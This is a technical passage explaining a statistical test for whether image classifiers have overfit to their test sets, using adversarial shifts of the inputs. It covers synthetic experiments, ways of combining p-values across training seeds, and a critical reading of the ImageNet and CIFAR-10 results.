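Werpachowski and colleagues tried the test on their artificial problem, where the sign of the first of 500 coordinates determines the label y and the other 499 coordinates are noise. The two classes are equally common and are centred at +1 and −1 on the first coordinate and at 0 on the others, with a standard deviation of √500 (about 22.4) in every coordinate. The researchers cut each class off just short of zero on the first coordinate, leaving a gap of 0.05 between the classes.

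The classifier is linear. It calculates w·x + b, where w is a vector of 500 weights and b is a constant, and returns the sign. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which is small when the classifier gives the correct label with a wide margin. The attack moves a correctly classified point in the direction that increases this loss fastest. For a linear classifier, that direction is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so

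x′ = x − ε y w/‖w‖.

The attack strength ε, which ranged from 0.01 to 100, is the distance the point moves.

They ran two versions, which differed in more than the relationship between the classifier and the test set:

| | Independent version | Dependent version |
|---|---|---|
| Test points | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Test points used in training | none | half |
| Penalty added to the loss | none | 10,000 × w₁² |
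| Accuracy on the training points | 100% | 100% |

In the independent version, they trained the classifier for 50,000 steps on 500 separate points, until the loss was zero up to numerical precision. In the dependent version, they penalized w₁, the weight on the only useful coordinate. Training ended with a penalized loss of 0.25. The cross-entropy part cannot be negative, so the penalty was at most 0.25 and w₁ was at most 0.005 in absolute value. With so little weight on the useful coordinate, the classifier separated its training points using the noise in the other 499, and its true risk was about 1/2, no better than guessing.

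The dependent classifier's test error should be about half that, or roughly 25%, because it makes no errors on the 500 test points used in training and errs on about half of the other 500. A developer who looked only at this score would conclude that the classifier had learned something useful.

Werpachowski and colleagues repeated each version 100 times, with new data and a newly trained classifier each time. In the independent version, the average p-value stayed very close to 1 at every attack strength, as expected from such a conservative bound, though individual runs occasionally went as low as 0.5. In the dependent version, the test rejected independence at a confidence level of about 100% for attack strengths from 10 to 50.

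The test failed to detect the dependence at strengths of 5 or less, and the transition to detecting it was fairly abrupt. The average p-value was 0.60 and the median 0.64 at a strength of 6, while nearly all the p-values were close to 0 at a strength of 20.

They also compared the basic and pairwise tests on a single run. In the dependent version, the two 97.5% intervals overlapped at strengths of 10 and 75, so the basic test missed the dependence at the 5% level. The pairwise test rejected independence at both strengths. This agrees with the calculation for 50,000 images, although one run is weak evidence of how often the basic test would fail.

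### The useful range of attack strength

For the linear classifier, weak attacks detect nothing because only points within ε of the decision boundary can make T differ from zero, and their share of the data is roughly proportional to ε. A correctly classified point farther away contributes 0 because the attack cannot move it across the boundary. A misclassified point farther away also contributes 0. Its weight is exactly 1 because the only point from which the attack could reach it is also misclassified, and the generator leaves misclassified points in place.

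In the dependent version, the boundary depends almost entirely on the noise coordinates, so the distance of a fresh point from it has a standard deviation of about 22.4. At ε = 0.1, about 0.4% of fresh points, or four in a test set of 1,000, lie close enough to the boundary to contribute to T. Each contributes about 1/2 or −1/2, because the densities on either side of the boundary are almost equal. Even if all four contributions were positive, T would be 0.002. With U = 2, the second term of the bound alone is 0.025 at the 5% level, so the test cannot reject.

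A strong attack fails because it moves points so far that their weights shrink. Consider a correctly classified point 15 units from the boundary. Moving it 20 units across the boundary puts it 5 units on the wrong side, where the data are slightly denser than at its starting point, so its weight is 0.55. Moving it 50 units puts it 35 units on the wrong side, with a weight of 0.27. Moving it 100 units gives it a weight of about 0.001.

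The original errors also stop contributing. An input could be moved onto a misclassified point 15 units from the boundary only if it started 85 units from the boundary on the correct side, where there are hardly any inputs. The misclassified point's weight h_g is therefore almost 1, so h_g − 1 is almost 0. As ε grows, every T_i that has a realistic chance of occurring approaches zero.

The same geometry gives a rough prediction of T for the dependent version. Assume that the 500 training points lie as far from the boundary as correctly classified fresh points do. The other 500 test points are fresh, so their contributions cancel on average, and T is half the average contribution of a training point:

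| Attack strength | Correctly classified points that cross the boundary | Their average weight | Predicted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 63% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 97% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At a strength of 20, the 5% threshold is about 0.057, so the test should reject easily. At 100, the predicted T is below even the second term of the bound. At 5, the predicted T is almost equal to the threshold of 0.043, but the actual test failed. A likely reason is that training pushes the boundary away from the training points, so a short move takes fewer of them across it than the calculation assumes.

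The unweighted adversarial error rate would be a poor guide to the right attack strength. In the dependent version, moves parallel to the true class boundary almost never change the true label, so the error rate approaches 100% for strong attacks, even though the test loses its power at those strengths. In the independent version, w has a larger component along the first coordinate, so very long moves would often change the true label. The generator then leaves more points in place, and the unweighted error falls back toward the test error.

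On real data, nobody knows the useful range of strengths in advance. An analyst can fix one strength before looking at the results, or try several and correct for the number tried. Reporting the smallest p-value without a correction would raise the false rejection rate. The simplest correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of strengths tried.

### What a rejection is evidence of

The dependent classifier fits noise instead of the coordinate that determines the label, and its developers trained it on half the test set. The test responds only to the second fault.

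If Werpachowski and colleagues had evaluated the same classifier on 1,000 fresh points, it would still be guessing, but it would be independent of those points. T would therefore average zero at every attack strength, and the test should not reject. The ordinary test error would be about 50%, which is enough to find the problem without a special test.

The independent version partly illustrates this. That classifier also labelled all its training points correctly in a problem with as many coordinates as training points, so it had ample opportunity to fit noise. The test gave p-values near 1 because the 10,000 test points were not used to train it. The experiment did not include a penalized classifier tested on 1,000 fresh points, so it changed the penalty, the size of the test set and the dependence all at once. The proof that the test is valid covers the missing case, but running it would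 have shown which of the faults the test detects.

A rejection on the test set is evidence that f depends on the test set. A classifier can memorise its training set completely without causing such a rejection. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Werpachowski and colleagues summarised the method as a way to conclude that a learner "has overfit to the training data", but that description is fair only if the analyst applies the test to the training data.

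The experiment also used extreme contamination, in which training on half the test set lowered the test error by about 25 percentage points. At a strength of 20, developers would have to train on about a fifth of the 1,000 test points for the expected T to reach the 5% threshold, by the same rough calculation as in the table.

Choosing a model by its test score usually has a much smaller effect. The thirty versions of a network from the start each have a risk of 20% and an independent score on 1,000 test images, and the best has a test error of about 17.4%. If the attack gives its errors an average weight of 0.5, the expected T is 0.5 × 0.026/0.8, or about 0.016. This is below the 5% threshold, which is about 0.047 with U = 1.5.

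A larger test set would not solve this, because the advantage from lucky selection shrinks at the same rate as the standard error of T. Even if the weights were close to zero, the expected T would be only 2.3 standard errors, below the threshold of at least 2.9. With an average weight of 0.5, the expected T would reach the threshold only if the developers chose from more than 4,000 independent versions.

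## P-values across repeated training runs

A trained network depends on its settings and on a *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Developers can fit the test set through either, by training the same network many times and keeping the run with the lowest test error, or by adjusting the architecture, learning rate and other settings until the test error falls. Fregonara and colleagues describe both habits in work on language models. The developers of BERT chose settings by their scores on a development set and, for some smaller tasks, kept the best of several training runs. The developers of RoBERTa, a later model, reported results on the same data they had used to choose which stage of training to keep.

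With one trained model, the pairwise test cannot distinguish a lucky seed from settings that fit the test set, because either can make T positive. Retraining with a new seed removes the advantage of a lucky seed, but if the settings fit the test set, every later run with those settings will also depend on it. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore propose retraining the model many times, changing only the seed. They use "architecture" to mean everything held fixed, including the training procedure and its settings.

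### The N-model test

The *N-model test* looks for dependence between an architecture, in this broad sense, and the test set:

1. Train N models, f₁ to f_N, that differ only in their seeds.
2. Build a separate generator g_j for each model, because an altered image that fools one model may not fool another.
3. For each test input X_i and each model f_j, calculate the difference T_i(f_j) between the weighted adversarial error and the ordinary error, as in the pairwise test.
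4. Average each input's differences over the models: T̄_i = (1/N) Σ_j T_i(f_j).
5. Apply the pairwise bound once to T̄₁, …, T̄_m, using their average, their standard deviation and the number of test inputs m.

The output is a single p-value for the whole set of models.

The test requires independence only among T̄₁, …, T̄_m, although Werpachowski and colleagues state the condition loosely, as if all the T_i(f_j) had to be independent of one another. Once the N models and their generators are fixed, T̄_i is a function of X_i alone. T̄₁, …, T̄_m are therefore independent if the test inputs are independent draws from the data distribution and the N models taken together are independent of those inputs. Each T̄_i also has a mean of zero, because every model's difference does.

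Retrained networks usually share a training set and get many of the same images wrong, so their results on one input are often correlated. However strong this correlation is, it doesn't affect the false rejection rate if the analyst averages each input's differences across models before testing. With 100 models and a correlation of 0.3 between any two models' differences on the same image, treating all m × N differences as separate draws would understate the standard error by a factor of about 5.5.

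### Why the p-value settles

Write σ for the standard deviation of the differences in a single run and ρ for the correlation between two runs' differences on the same input. Then

variance of T̄_i = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Averaging over N runs reduces the variance from the seed but not the variance the runs share. If the settings fit the test set, the expected average difference stays the same as N grows while the noise around it falls, so the statistical test gains power.

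The invented example from the single-model test had 50,000 images, U = 1.5 and σ = 0.25, and an average difference of 0.002 gave a p-value of 0.74. Suppose that ρ is 0.3 and the average difference stays at 0.002:

| Models averaged | Standard deviation of T̄_i | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| Unlimited | 0.137 | 0.074 |

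Most of the drop in the p-value comes from the first ten models. After that, the p-value approaches a limit of 0.074, because more models do not add test images. Doubling the number of test images to 100,000 would lower the limit to about 0.002.

Even if averaging removed all the variance, the second term of the bound, 3U ln(3/δ)/m, would remain. With 10,000 images and U = 1.5, this term equals 0.18 percentage points at the 5% level. The test cannot reject if the average difference is smaller than that, however many models the analyst trains.

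Retraining also can't correct for an unusual test set. If the test set happens to contain too few of the images that this architecture tends to misclassify, the average difference settles above zero because all N models are evaluated on the same images. The bound allows for this, so the test remains valid. But a p-value that barely changes between groups of runs only shows that the seeds no longer matter much, and it may still be a false alarm.

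### Lucky seeds escape the test

The N-model test cannot detect seed selection, because new seeds replace the one the developers chose. Even if the analyst includes the published model among the N, its lucky score has a weight of only 1/N in each average.

As with the best of thirty versions, the gain from picking the best seed is usually too small for the single-model test to detect. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Picard in which the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet50 across 50 seeds had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5% between best and worst. The best seed would then be about 0.25 percentage points above the average. If all of that gain were luck, the expected T for a classifier like the one in the example would be about 0.08 percentage points, below the 5% significance threshold of 0.36.

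Most of it is probably luck. The same paper cites a 2023 study in which Jordan compared seeds on two test sets. Seeds that did better on one set did no better on average on the other, and the correlation was only 3.1%.

Werpachowski and colleagues suggest looking for seed selection by comparing each run's p-value with its test error. A simpler check uses only the test errors. If the published model is an ordinary run of the stated procedure, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with N new runs, so the probability that it beats all of them is at most 1/(N + 1), or 5% with 19 new runs. If it does beat them all, its seed may have been selected, but a difference in code or hardware could also explain the result.

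### Synthetic results at attack strength 6

Werpachowski and colleagues tried the N-model test on the dependent version of their artificial problem at an attack strength of 6. The 100 single-run p-values in this setting had a mean of 0.598 and a median of 0.639.

Averaging lowered the p-values considerably. Four separate groups of 25 runs gave 0.185, 0.160, 0.066 and 0.194, and all 100 runs together gave 0.115. For the independent version at a strength of 10, the p-values stayed close to 1 with N equal to 1, 2 and 10.

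None of the five averaged p-values is below 0.05, so a test at the 5% level would have missed the dependence. An average difference of about 0.021, with a single-run standard deviation of about 0.18, would explain the pattern. With these values, 1,000 test points and U = 2, the formula gives p-values of 0.53 for one run, 0.14 for 25 and 0.115 for 100. The p-value approaches 0.09 as the number of runs increases, so averaging over more runs could not have led to a rejection without a larger difference or more test points.

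The experiment also differs from the test's intended use. Every run used new data, so averaging the differences at the 17th test point, for example, combined unrelated points from different runs. This makes ρ zero, so the variance falls in proportion to 1/N.

On a real benchmark, every run uses the same test set and ρ is usually positive. If ρ had been 0.3 here, the same average difference would have given a p-value of about 0.28 for 100 runs instead of 0.115. For this linear classifier, ρ might have been much higher, since retraining on the same data would probably produce a similar decision boundary each time. The synthetic result confirms that averaging reduces noise, but it overstates the benefit for an analyst with one fixed test set. The CIFAR-10 experiments in the next section kept the test set fixed.

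### Combining p-values instead

The N-model test requires the differences for each image, so an analyst who has only the p-values from several runs cannot use it. The analyst can still combine the p-values, but they are not independent if the runs share a test set, because an unusual test set can make many of them low at once.

Fisher's method, the classic way to combine p-values, multiplies them and compares the product with what independent p-values would produce. If 20 runs are so alike that they all return the same p-value, Fisher's method rejects at the 1% level whenever that value is below about 0.20. If the shared p-value is uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis, the false rejection rate is therefore about 20% instead of 1%. The pairwise test's p-values are conservative, which offsets part of this error, but not necessarily enough of it.

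The plain average of p-values from repeated training runs is not necessarily a valid p-value. For example, suppose P₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and P₂ equals 0.1 − P₁ when P₁ is at most 0.1 and equals P₁ otherwise. Both are valid p-values, but their average is exactly 0.05 whenever P₁ is at most 0.1, so an analyst who rejects at 0.05 would falsely reject 10% of the time.

Twice the average of the p-values is a valid p-value, however many there are and however they depend on each other. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit this result to Rüschendorf and note that no factor smaller than 2 works in general. The example with P₁ and P₂ shows why, because it needs the full factor of 2. Vovk and Wang also show that the geometric mean becomes valid when multiplied by e, about 2.72. Fisher's method also uses the geometric mean, as *Trade-off between validity and efficiency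 of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) points out, but its threshold is valid only if the p-values are independent.

Quantile rules use the sorted p-values. Rüger showed in 1978 that if the analyst chooses k in advance, multiplying the k-th smallest of K p-values by K/k gives a valid p-value. For an even number of runs, twice the median is therefore valid. If the analyst instead chooses the k that gives the lowest result, that result must also be multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 5.2 for 100 runs. *Ancestor regression in structural vector autoregressive models* (2024) derives this second rule by adapting a method that Meinshausen and colleagues published in 2009. Vovk and Wang attribute the same formula to Hommel.

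When a test splits the data at random, its p-value depends on the split. Meinshausen and colleagues called this a "p-value lottery". Random seeds create a similar lottery. If the analyst draws the seeds in the same way for every run, the p-values have the useful property of being *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on the order of the runs.

*Combining exchangeable p-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) uses this property to improve on doubling the average. After each run, the analyst doubles the average of the p-values so far, and the combined p-value is the smallest result up to that point. If three runs give 0.03, 0.01 and 0.20, the doubled running averages are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.16. The combined p-value is 0.04, whereas doubling the average of all three gives 0.16.

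The analyst must process the runs in the order they finished training or in a random order, and cannot rearrange them after seeing the p-values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that a rule can gain from exchangeability only if it uses the order. A published model that the developers selected for its score also breaks exchangeability, so it does not belong in the sequence.

With more computation, an analyst can estimate how the p-values depend on one another instead of guarding against the worst-case dependence. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) does this by repeating the analysis on subsamples of the data to calibrate the average p-value. Gasparin and colleagues expect such subsampling to have more power when its assumptions hold, but its guarantee applies only in large samples.

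*E-values* can be combined across runs without correcting for dependence. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose mean is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so large values are evidence against the null. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, whatever the dependence between them. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a test that rejects the null at level α when this average reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

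Converting p-values into e-values weakens the evidence. The valid conversion 1/(2√p), for example, turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of only 5. Calculating e-values directly from the test differences may work better. For a fixed λ between 0 and 1, the product of 1 + λT_i over all the test inputs is never negative and has a mean of 1 under independence, because the T_i are independent, have mean zero and never fall below −1. An analyst could calculate this product for each run and average the results. Werpachowski and colleagues did not try this, so its power on real images is unknown.

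| Rule | Combined p-value for K runs | Condition on the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | From the product of the p-values | Independent |
| Bonferroni | K × the smallest | None |
| Median (K even) | 2 × the median | None |
| Average | 2 × the average | None |
| Running average | Smallest value of 2 × the average so far | Exchangeable, in an order fixed without looking at the results |
| E-values | 1 ÷ the average e-value | None |

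For the synthetic runs, doubling the mean p-value of 0.598 gives 1.20, and doubling the median gives 1.28. Both exceed 1, so neither rule rejects independence at any level. The N-model test gave a p-value of 0.115 on the same runs.

The N-model test does better because it averages out the noise before applying the bound. Each single-run p-value already reflects that run's noise and the conservative bound, and averaging the p-values afterwards does not recover the lost power. The combined p-value is also twice the average of the single-run p-values, so many weak results cannot produce a strong one. This rule does protect the analyst from reporting one lucky or unlucky run.

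### How much results vary between seeds

The usual standard error of a test score does not include variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this variation for a fine-tuned language model by changing only the seed, with the benchmark fixed and no randomness in the model's answers. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

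With few runs, it is hard to tell which of two methods is better. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) trained three variants of an image-recognition system with three seeds each and tested them on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. The mean accuracies were between 85.1% and 85.3%, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points. For one pair of variants, the mean difference was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.7. With three runs, the estimate of the standard deviation is so uncertain that the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual 2.

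Adding runs makes the estimate of mean accuracy more precise without reducing the variation between runs. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) trained ResNet-50 on a small set of object images and found a mean accuracy of 0.573 over 8 runs and 0.580 over 80, with a standard deviation of 0.03 both times. The standard error of the mean fell from about 0.011 to 0.003. The paper also notes that runs can differ even with the same seed, because graphics processors do not always perform parallel operations in the same order. Publishing the seed therefore does not guarantee that others can reproduce the model.

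Other properties can vary between training runs even when accuracy is stable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measured how often a verifier could prove that no small change to an input would alter the classifier's answer. Over 10 seeds, this figure had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst seeds.

Reliance on a spurious feature may vary in the same way, but none of these experiments measured it. The closest evidence comes from *Sherpa* (2026), which trained a language model to teach other models and then tested the students. Across three seeds, student accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on the kinds of task used in training and 2.6 points on other kinds. This pattern could arise because the runs learned different shortcuts, or by chance, since there were only three seeds and accuracy was averaged over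 four tasks of the training kinds but only three of the other kinds.

Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal such variation. To measure it in X-ray networks, an analyst would have to repeat a direct test, such as swapping the markers between images, on every run and report the spread of the results.

### A procedure for reporting repeated runs

1. Before looking at any test results, fix the settings, the generator and its strength, the number of runs and the method of combining them.
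2. Train every model with a new seed and keep all the runs, including poor ones. Report the published model separately, along with its rank among the new runs.
3. Give the mean, standard deviation and range of the test error over the runs. State separately the standard error that comes from the number of test images.
4. Apply the N-model test once to all the new runs. Report the average difference with its sign, the standard deviation of the T̄_i, the number of images, the number of models and the p-value.
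5. Repeat the test on separate groups of runs to see whether the p-value has settled. Werpachowski and colleagues use each run in only one group of a given size. These p-values still share a test set, so don't count them as independent confirmations.
6. If only single-run p-values are available, use twice their average, or the running-average rule if the order of the runs is known. Do not report the smallest p-value without a correction.
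7. To compare two architectures, also vary the data splits and the other sources of randomness. Fregonara and colleagues follow earlier work in reporting how often one method beats the other over repeated runs, with each tie counting as half a win.

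## The test on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

To test real image classifiers, Werpachowski and colleagues needed weights they could compute without knowing the density of photographs. They computed these weights by shifting each image a few pixels and counting.

### Why shifting gives a known weight

The generator g may shift an image by up to ε pixels horizontally and vertically. It leaves misclassified images in place, as G2 requires. If f classifies an image correctly, g searches for a shift that makes f misclassify it and applies that shift if it finds one. Otherwise, g leaves the image unchanged. A shift of a few pixels rarely changes what a photograph shows, so G1 should usually hold.

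To satisfy G3, Werpachowski and colleagues assume that a photograph and its slightly shifted copy are equally likely. Take an image x that f misclassifies, and let n(x) be the number of shifted copies of x that g maps onto x. Under the assumption, each of these copies has density p(x), so

p_g(x) = p(x) + n(x) × p(x) = p(x) × (1 + n(x)).

The unknown density then cancels from the ratio:

h_g(x) = p(x)/p_g(x) = 1/(1 + n(x)).

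A misclassified image has a weight of 1 if g maps no neighbours to it, and 1/4 if g maps three neighbours to it. To find n(x), the analyst applies g to every shifted copy of x and counts how many it maps to x.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) measured how often a one-pixel shift changed a network's answer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Moving the cropping window by one pixel diagonally changed the answer for 5 to 14% of photographs in most of the networks for which the paper gives figures. When the photograph was shrunk and moved by one pixel inside a black frame, the figure reached almost 30%. The paper attributes the problem partly to subsampling, in which a network keeps only some positions of its internal feature maps, so a feature can fall between them.

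The test therefore relies on a defect of the classifier, its sensitivity to shifts. Azulay and Weiss also trained a small CIFAR-10 network without subsampling, and shifts never changed its predictions. For such a network, g would leave every image in place and T would be zero, even if the developers had trained it on the test set.

### Which shift the generator picks

Often several shifts of an image fool the classifier. Werpachowski and colleagues tried two deterministic rules for choosing among them:

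- **Strongest:** pick the shift at which the score of some wrong class exceeds the score of the correct class by the most.
- **Nearest:** pick the shortest shift that produces an error.

Both rules succeed on the same images, so they give the same unweighted adversarial error. The weights differ because the rules map images to different adversarial examples.

For example, take five equally likely crops of one photograph, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right and spaced one pixel apart. Suppose f errs on crops 1 and 5, more badly on 5, and g may shift a crop by up to three pixels. Under the nearest rule, crop 2 moves to 1 and crop 4 moves to 5. Crop 3 is equally close to both, and a fixed tie-breaking rule sends it to 1. The weights are 1/3 at crop 1 and 1/2 at crop 5. Under the strongest rule, crops 2, 3 and 4 all move to 5, so the weights are 1 at crop 1 and 1/4 at crop 5. Both rules give a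 weighted estimate of 2/5, which is the true risk.

The strongest rule tends to gather many images at a few bad errors. This lowers the weights of the new errors and raises the weights of errors already in the data, as at crop 1.

Werpachowski and colleagues also tried two random baselines, to see how much the search for errors contributes. One moves each correctly classified image by a random shift, and the other can also leave it in place. For both baselines, n(x) becomes the sum, over x's neighbours, of the probability that each one moves to x. If 90 of the 120 possible neighbours of an error are correctly classified and each picks one of its 120 shifts at random, the error's weight is 1/(1 + 90/120), or about 0.57.

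### Why 16 spare pixels allow shifts of only five

VGG16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. The standard preparation rescales each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels long, then crops the centre. This leaves at least 16 pixels of the photograph on every side of the crop, so the analyst can shift an image by moving the cropping window, without filling in missing pixels.

Calculating a weight takes three shifts in succession:

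1. Shift the original image x by up to ε pixels to find an error x′.
2. Shift x′ by up to ε pixels to find each neighbour x″ that might also map to x′.
3. Shift each x″ by up to ε pixels to see where g actually sends it.

The last crop can be up to 3ε pixels from the first, so with 16 spare pixels, ε can be at most 5. This gives 11 × 11 − 1 = 120 shifts. The calculation can involve up to 31 × 31 = 961 different crops of a single photograph.

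### The ImageNet results

In 2019, Werpachowski and colleagues published ImageNet results for networks that were already several years old. They first applied the pairwise test to VGG16 and its 1,271,167 training images. Because a network depends on the images it was trained on, this checked whether the test could detect a known dependence. With the strongest rule, the test rejected independence at a confidence level of 99.9994%. It didn't detect the dependence with the nearest rule or the random baselines. The basic test also failed to detect it, because its two confidence intervals overlapped even with more than a million images.

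On the 50,000 test images, the strongest generator gave a p-value of 0.96 and the others gave 1. The N-model test, which averages each image's difference over multiple training runs, also gave a p-value of 1 for 120 runs of ResNet50, a later network.

They offer several possible explanations. Fitting a test set of 50,000 images by hand is difficult. For years, training on ImageNet was so expensive that researchers tried relatively few architectures, and they often designed these for efficiency on the available hardware as well as accuracy. The test may also be too weak. When Werpachowski and colleagues ran it on random subsets of the training images, it failed to detect the classifier's dependence on those images at sample sizes similar to that of the test set.

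The test is weak with only 50,000 images. Its p-value has the form 3 exp(−m × s²), where s depends on T, σ and U but not on the number of images m, so a p-value from one sample size can be converted to another. If the 50,000 test images had shown the same T and σ as the full training set, the p-value would have been 1. Choosing an architecture by its test scores should produce a much weaker signal than training on the images directly, so the null result is little evidence about whether repeated use of ImageNet's test set has led to overfitting.

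The training-set difference was also tiny. Shifting the images raised the error rate by only about 7.7%. Even if this figure is in percentage points, σ was at most about 0.2, because each new error has a weight of 1/2 or less. The reported confidence level then implies that T was less than about 0.1 percentage points. With an effect this small, it is important that the density assumption holds almost exactly.

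### CIFAR-10 in the first version of the paper

The first version of the paper reported a more striking result on CIFAR-10. The dataset's images are only 32 × 32 pixels and have no spare border, so Werpachowski and colleagues enlarged them to 44 × 44 and cut out 32 × 32 crops. They always used the central crop as the test image, which left a margin of six pixels on every side and allowed shifts of two pixels.

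The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,250 training runs of a network similar to VGG, with the same training and test sets each time. On the training images, the test with the strongest rule rejected the null hypothesis in almost all runs, with a mean p-value of 0.023. On the 10,000 test images, the single-run p-values ranged from 0 to 1, with a median of about 0.53, and a quarter of them equalled 1.

Averaging over runs made the result much clearer. Five separate groups of 250 models gave p-values between 0.027 and 0.036, and all 1,250 together gave 0.028. Four versions of another architecture, the Wide ResNet, produced similar results:

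| Architecture | Models | Mean test error on the enlarged images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like | 1,250 | 7.85% | 0.028 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 125 | 5.73% | 0.024 |
| Wide ResNet-22-10 | 125 | 5.80% | 0.021 |
| Wide ResNet-16-8 | 125 | 6.45% | 0.033 |
| Wide ResNet-40-2 | 125 | 7.24% | 0.014 |

All five p-values are below 0.05, but they share the same 10,000 images and any error in the density assumption.

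Enlarging the images could have changed the benchmark. To check this, Werpachowski and colleagues compared the VGG-like models with models they had trained on the original images. Of the images that at least one kind of model misclassified, both misclassified 32.5%, compared with the 3.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. When both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong label about 67% of the time. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model behave alike, but it doesn't test whether shifted images are as likely as central ones.

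They also looked for signs that the test could detect seed selection. Runs with a lower test error tended to have lower p-values, with a correlation of 0.49, whereas the training error had almost no relationship with the p-value. The correlation with test error could arise even if nobody had selected a seed, because a run that happens to make few errors on the test images tends to have a larger T.

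As a control, Werpachowski and colleagues applied the test to CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that Recht and colleagues collected in 2018 by the rules used for CIFAR-10. The VGG-like architecture was independent of these images. In 998 of the 1,250 runs, the single-run p-value was 1, and the N-model test on all the runs gave a p-value of 0.70. Werpachowski and colleagues concluded that they had strong evidence that both architectures had overfit to the CIFAR-10 test set, but warned that the test had less power on the smaller control set.

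### How centred photographs cause a false alarm

The NeurIPS version leaves out the CIFAR-10 experiments and says that centred images violate the density assumption. There seems to be no further published explanation for the removal.

If most photographs of frogs have the frog in the middle, a copy with the frog two pixels to the left is less likely than the original. G3 then fails, and the weight 1/(1 + n) is wrong. The consequences also depend on where the classifier makes its errors.

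Suppose that each object has two possible photographs, one centred and one shifted, and that a share q of all photographs are centred. For a share a of the objects, f errs only on the shifted photograph. For a share b, it errs only on the centred one, and it gets the remaining objects right in both positions. The generator moves each correctly classified photograph of the first two groups onto its misclassified counterpart. The analyst counts n = 1 and uses a weight of 1/2 for every error, so the weighted estimate averages (a + b)/2. The true risk is a(1 − q) + bq. If f is independent of the test set, the average of T is therefore

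(a + b)/2 − a(1 − q) − bq = (a − b) × (q − 1/2).

This is zero if the two positions are equally common (q = 1/2), as G3 requires, or if f makes errors of the two kinds equally often (a = b). But if photographs are usually centred and f does better on centred ones, T is positive on average even without overfitting.

For instance, suppose q = 0.8, a = 0.1 and b = 0. The risk is 2%, but the weighted estimate averages 5%. With 10,000 images, the pairwise test rejects at the 5% level once T exceeds about 0.6 percentage points, so a difference of 3 points would almost always lead to a rejection. The correct weight at each error is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, which would bring the average estimate back to 2%.

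A much smaller imbalance could explain the CIFAR-10 result. If the averaged differences had a standard deviation of about 0.1, the p-value of 0.028 would correspond to a T of about 0.5 percentage points. The formula gives a T of that size if a exceeds b by 3 percentage points and two-thirds of the photographs are centred.

We can expect a to exceed b because networks learn from photographs that people have composed. Azulay and Weiss found that networks become insensitive to shifts mainly on images that resemble their training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for photographs very similar to the training set, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical photographs.

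In the first version, Werpachowski and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They excluded images that a procedure had centred, and suggested training on randomly shifted images in such cases. They trained the CIFAR-10 models on random crops, which may reduce the difference between a and b but doesn't affect q, because q describes the test images. They would also have had to shift the test images at random to make nearby positions equally common.

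### Reading the control samples again

CIFAR-10.1 offers a way to distinguish overfitting from a faulty density assumption. Overfitting to the CIFAR-10 test set should make T positive there and leave it near zero on CIFAR-10.1. Centred photographs should produce a similar T on both. The p-values of 0.028 and 0.70 seem to favour overfitting, but they come from samples of different sizes. The next table converts each p-value to the size of the sample it is compared with, using the formula above and U = 1.5:

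| Images tested | Number | Reported p-value | p-value for the same T and σ at the other size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 | 0.028 | 1 (with 2,000 images) |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.002 (with 10,000 images) |
| ImageNet training set | 1,271,167 | 0.000006 | 1 (with 50,000 images) |
| ImageNet test set | 50,000 | 0.96 | below 10⁻¹⁰ (with 1,271,167 images) |

Relative to the spread, the difference on CIFAR-10.1 was at least as large as the one on CIFAR-10. It was more than two standard errors from zero, even though the CIFAR-10.1 images could not have influenced the architecture. When Werpachowski and colleagues ran the test on random subsets of 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the results were similar to those for CIFAR-10.1. They took this as a sign that the control lacked power. It also means that the control did not distinguish the supposedly overfitted test set from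 an independent one.

With only 2,000 images, the difference could still be due to chance, and we can't tell its sign from the p-value. If T was positive on both sets, though, centred photographs explain the results better than overfitting does.

The last two rows are reason for a similar doubt about ImageNet. Relative to the spread, the difference on the test set was at least as large as the one that gave 99.9994% confidence on the training set. The test-set difference was probably less than two standard errors from zero, so it may be due to chance. But the test set is too small to rule out a bias of less than 0.1 percentage points, which would be enough to explain the rejection on the training set. In the two-photograph model, q = 0.53 would produce such a bias if a exceeds b by 3 points.

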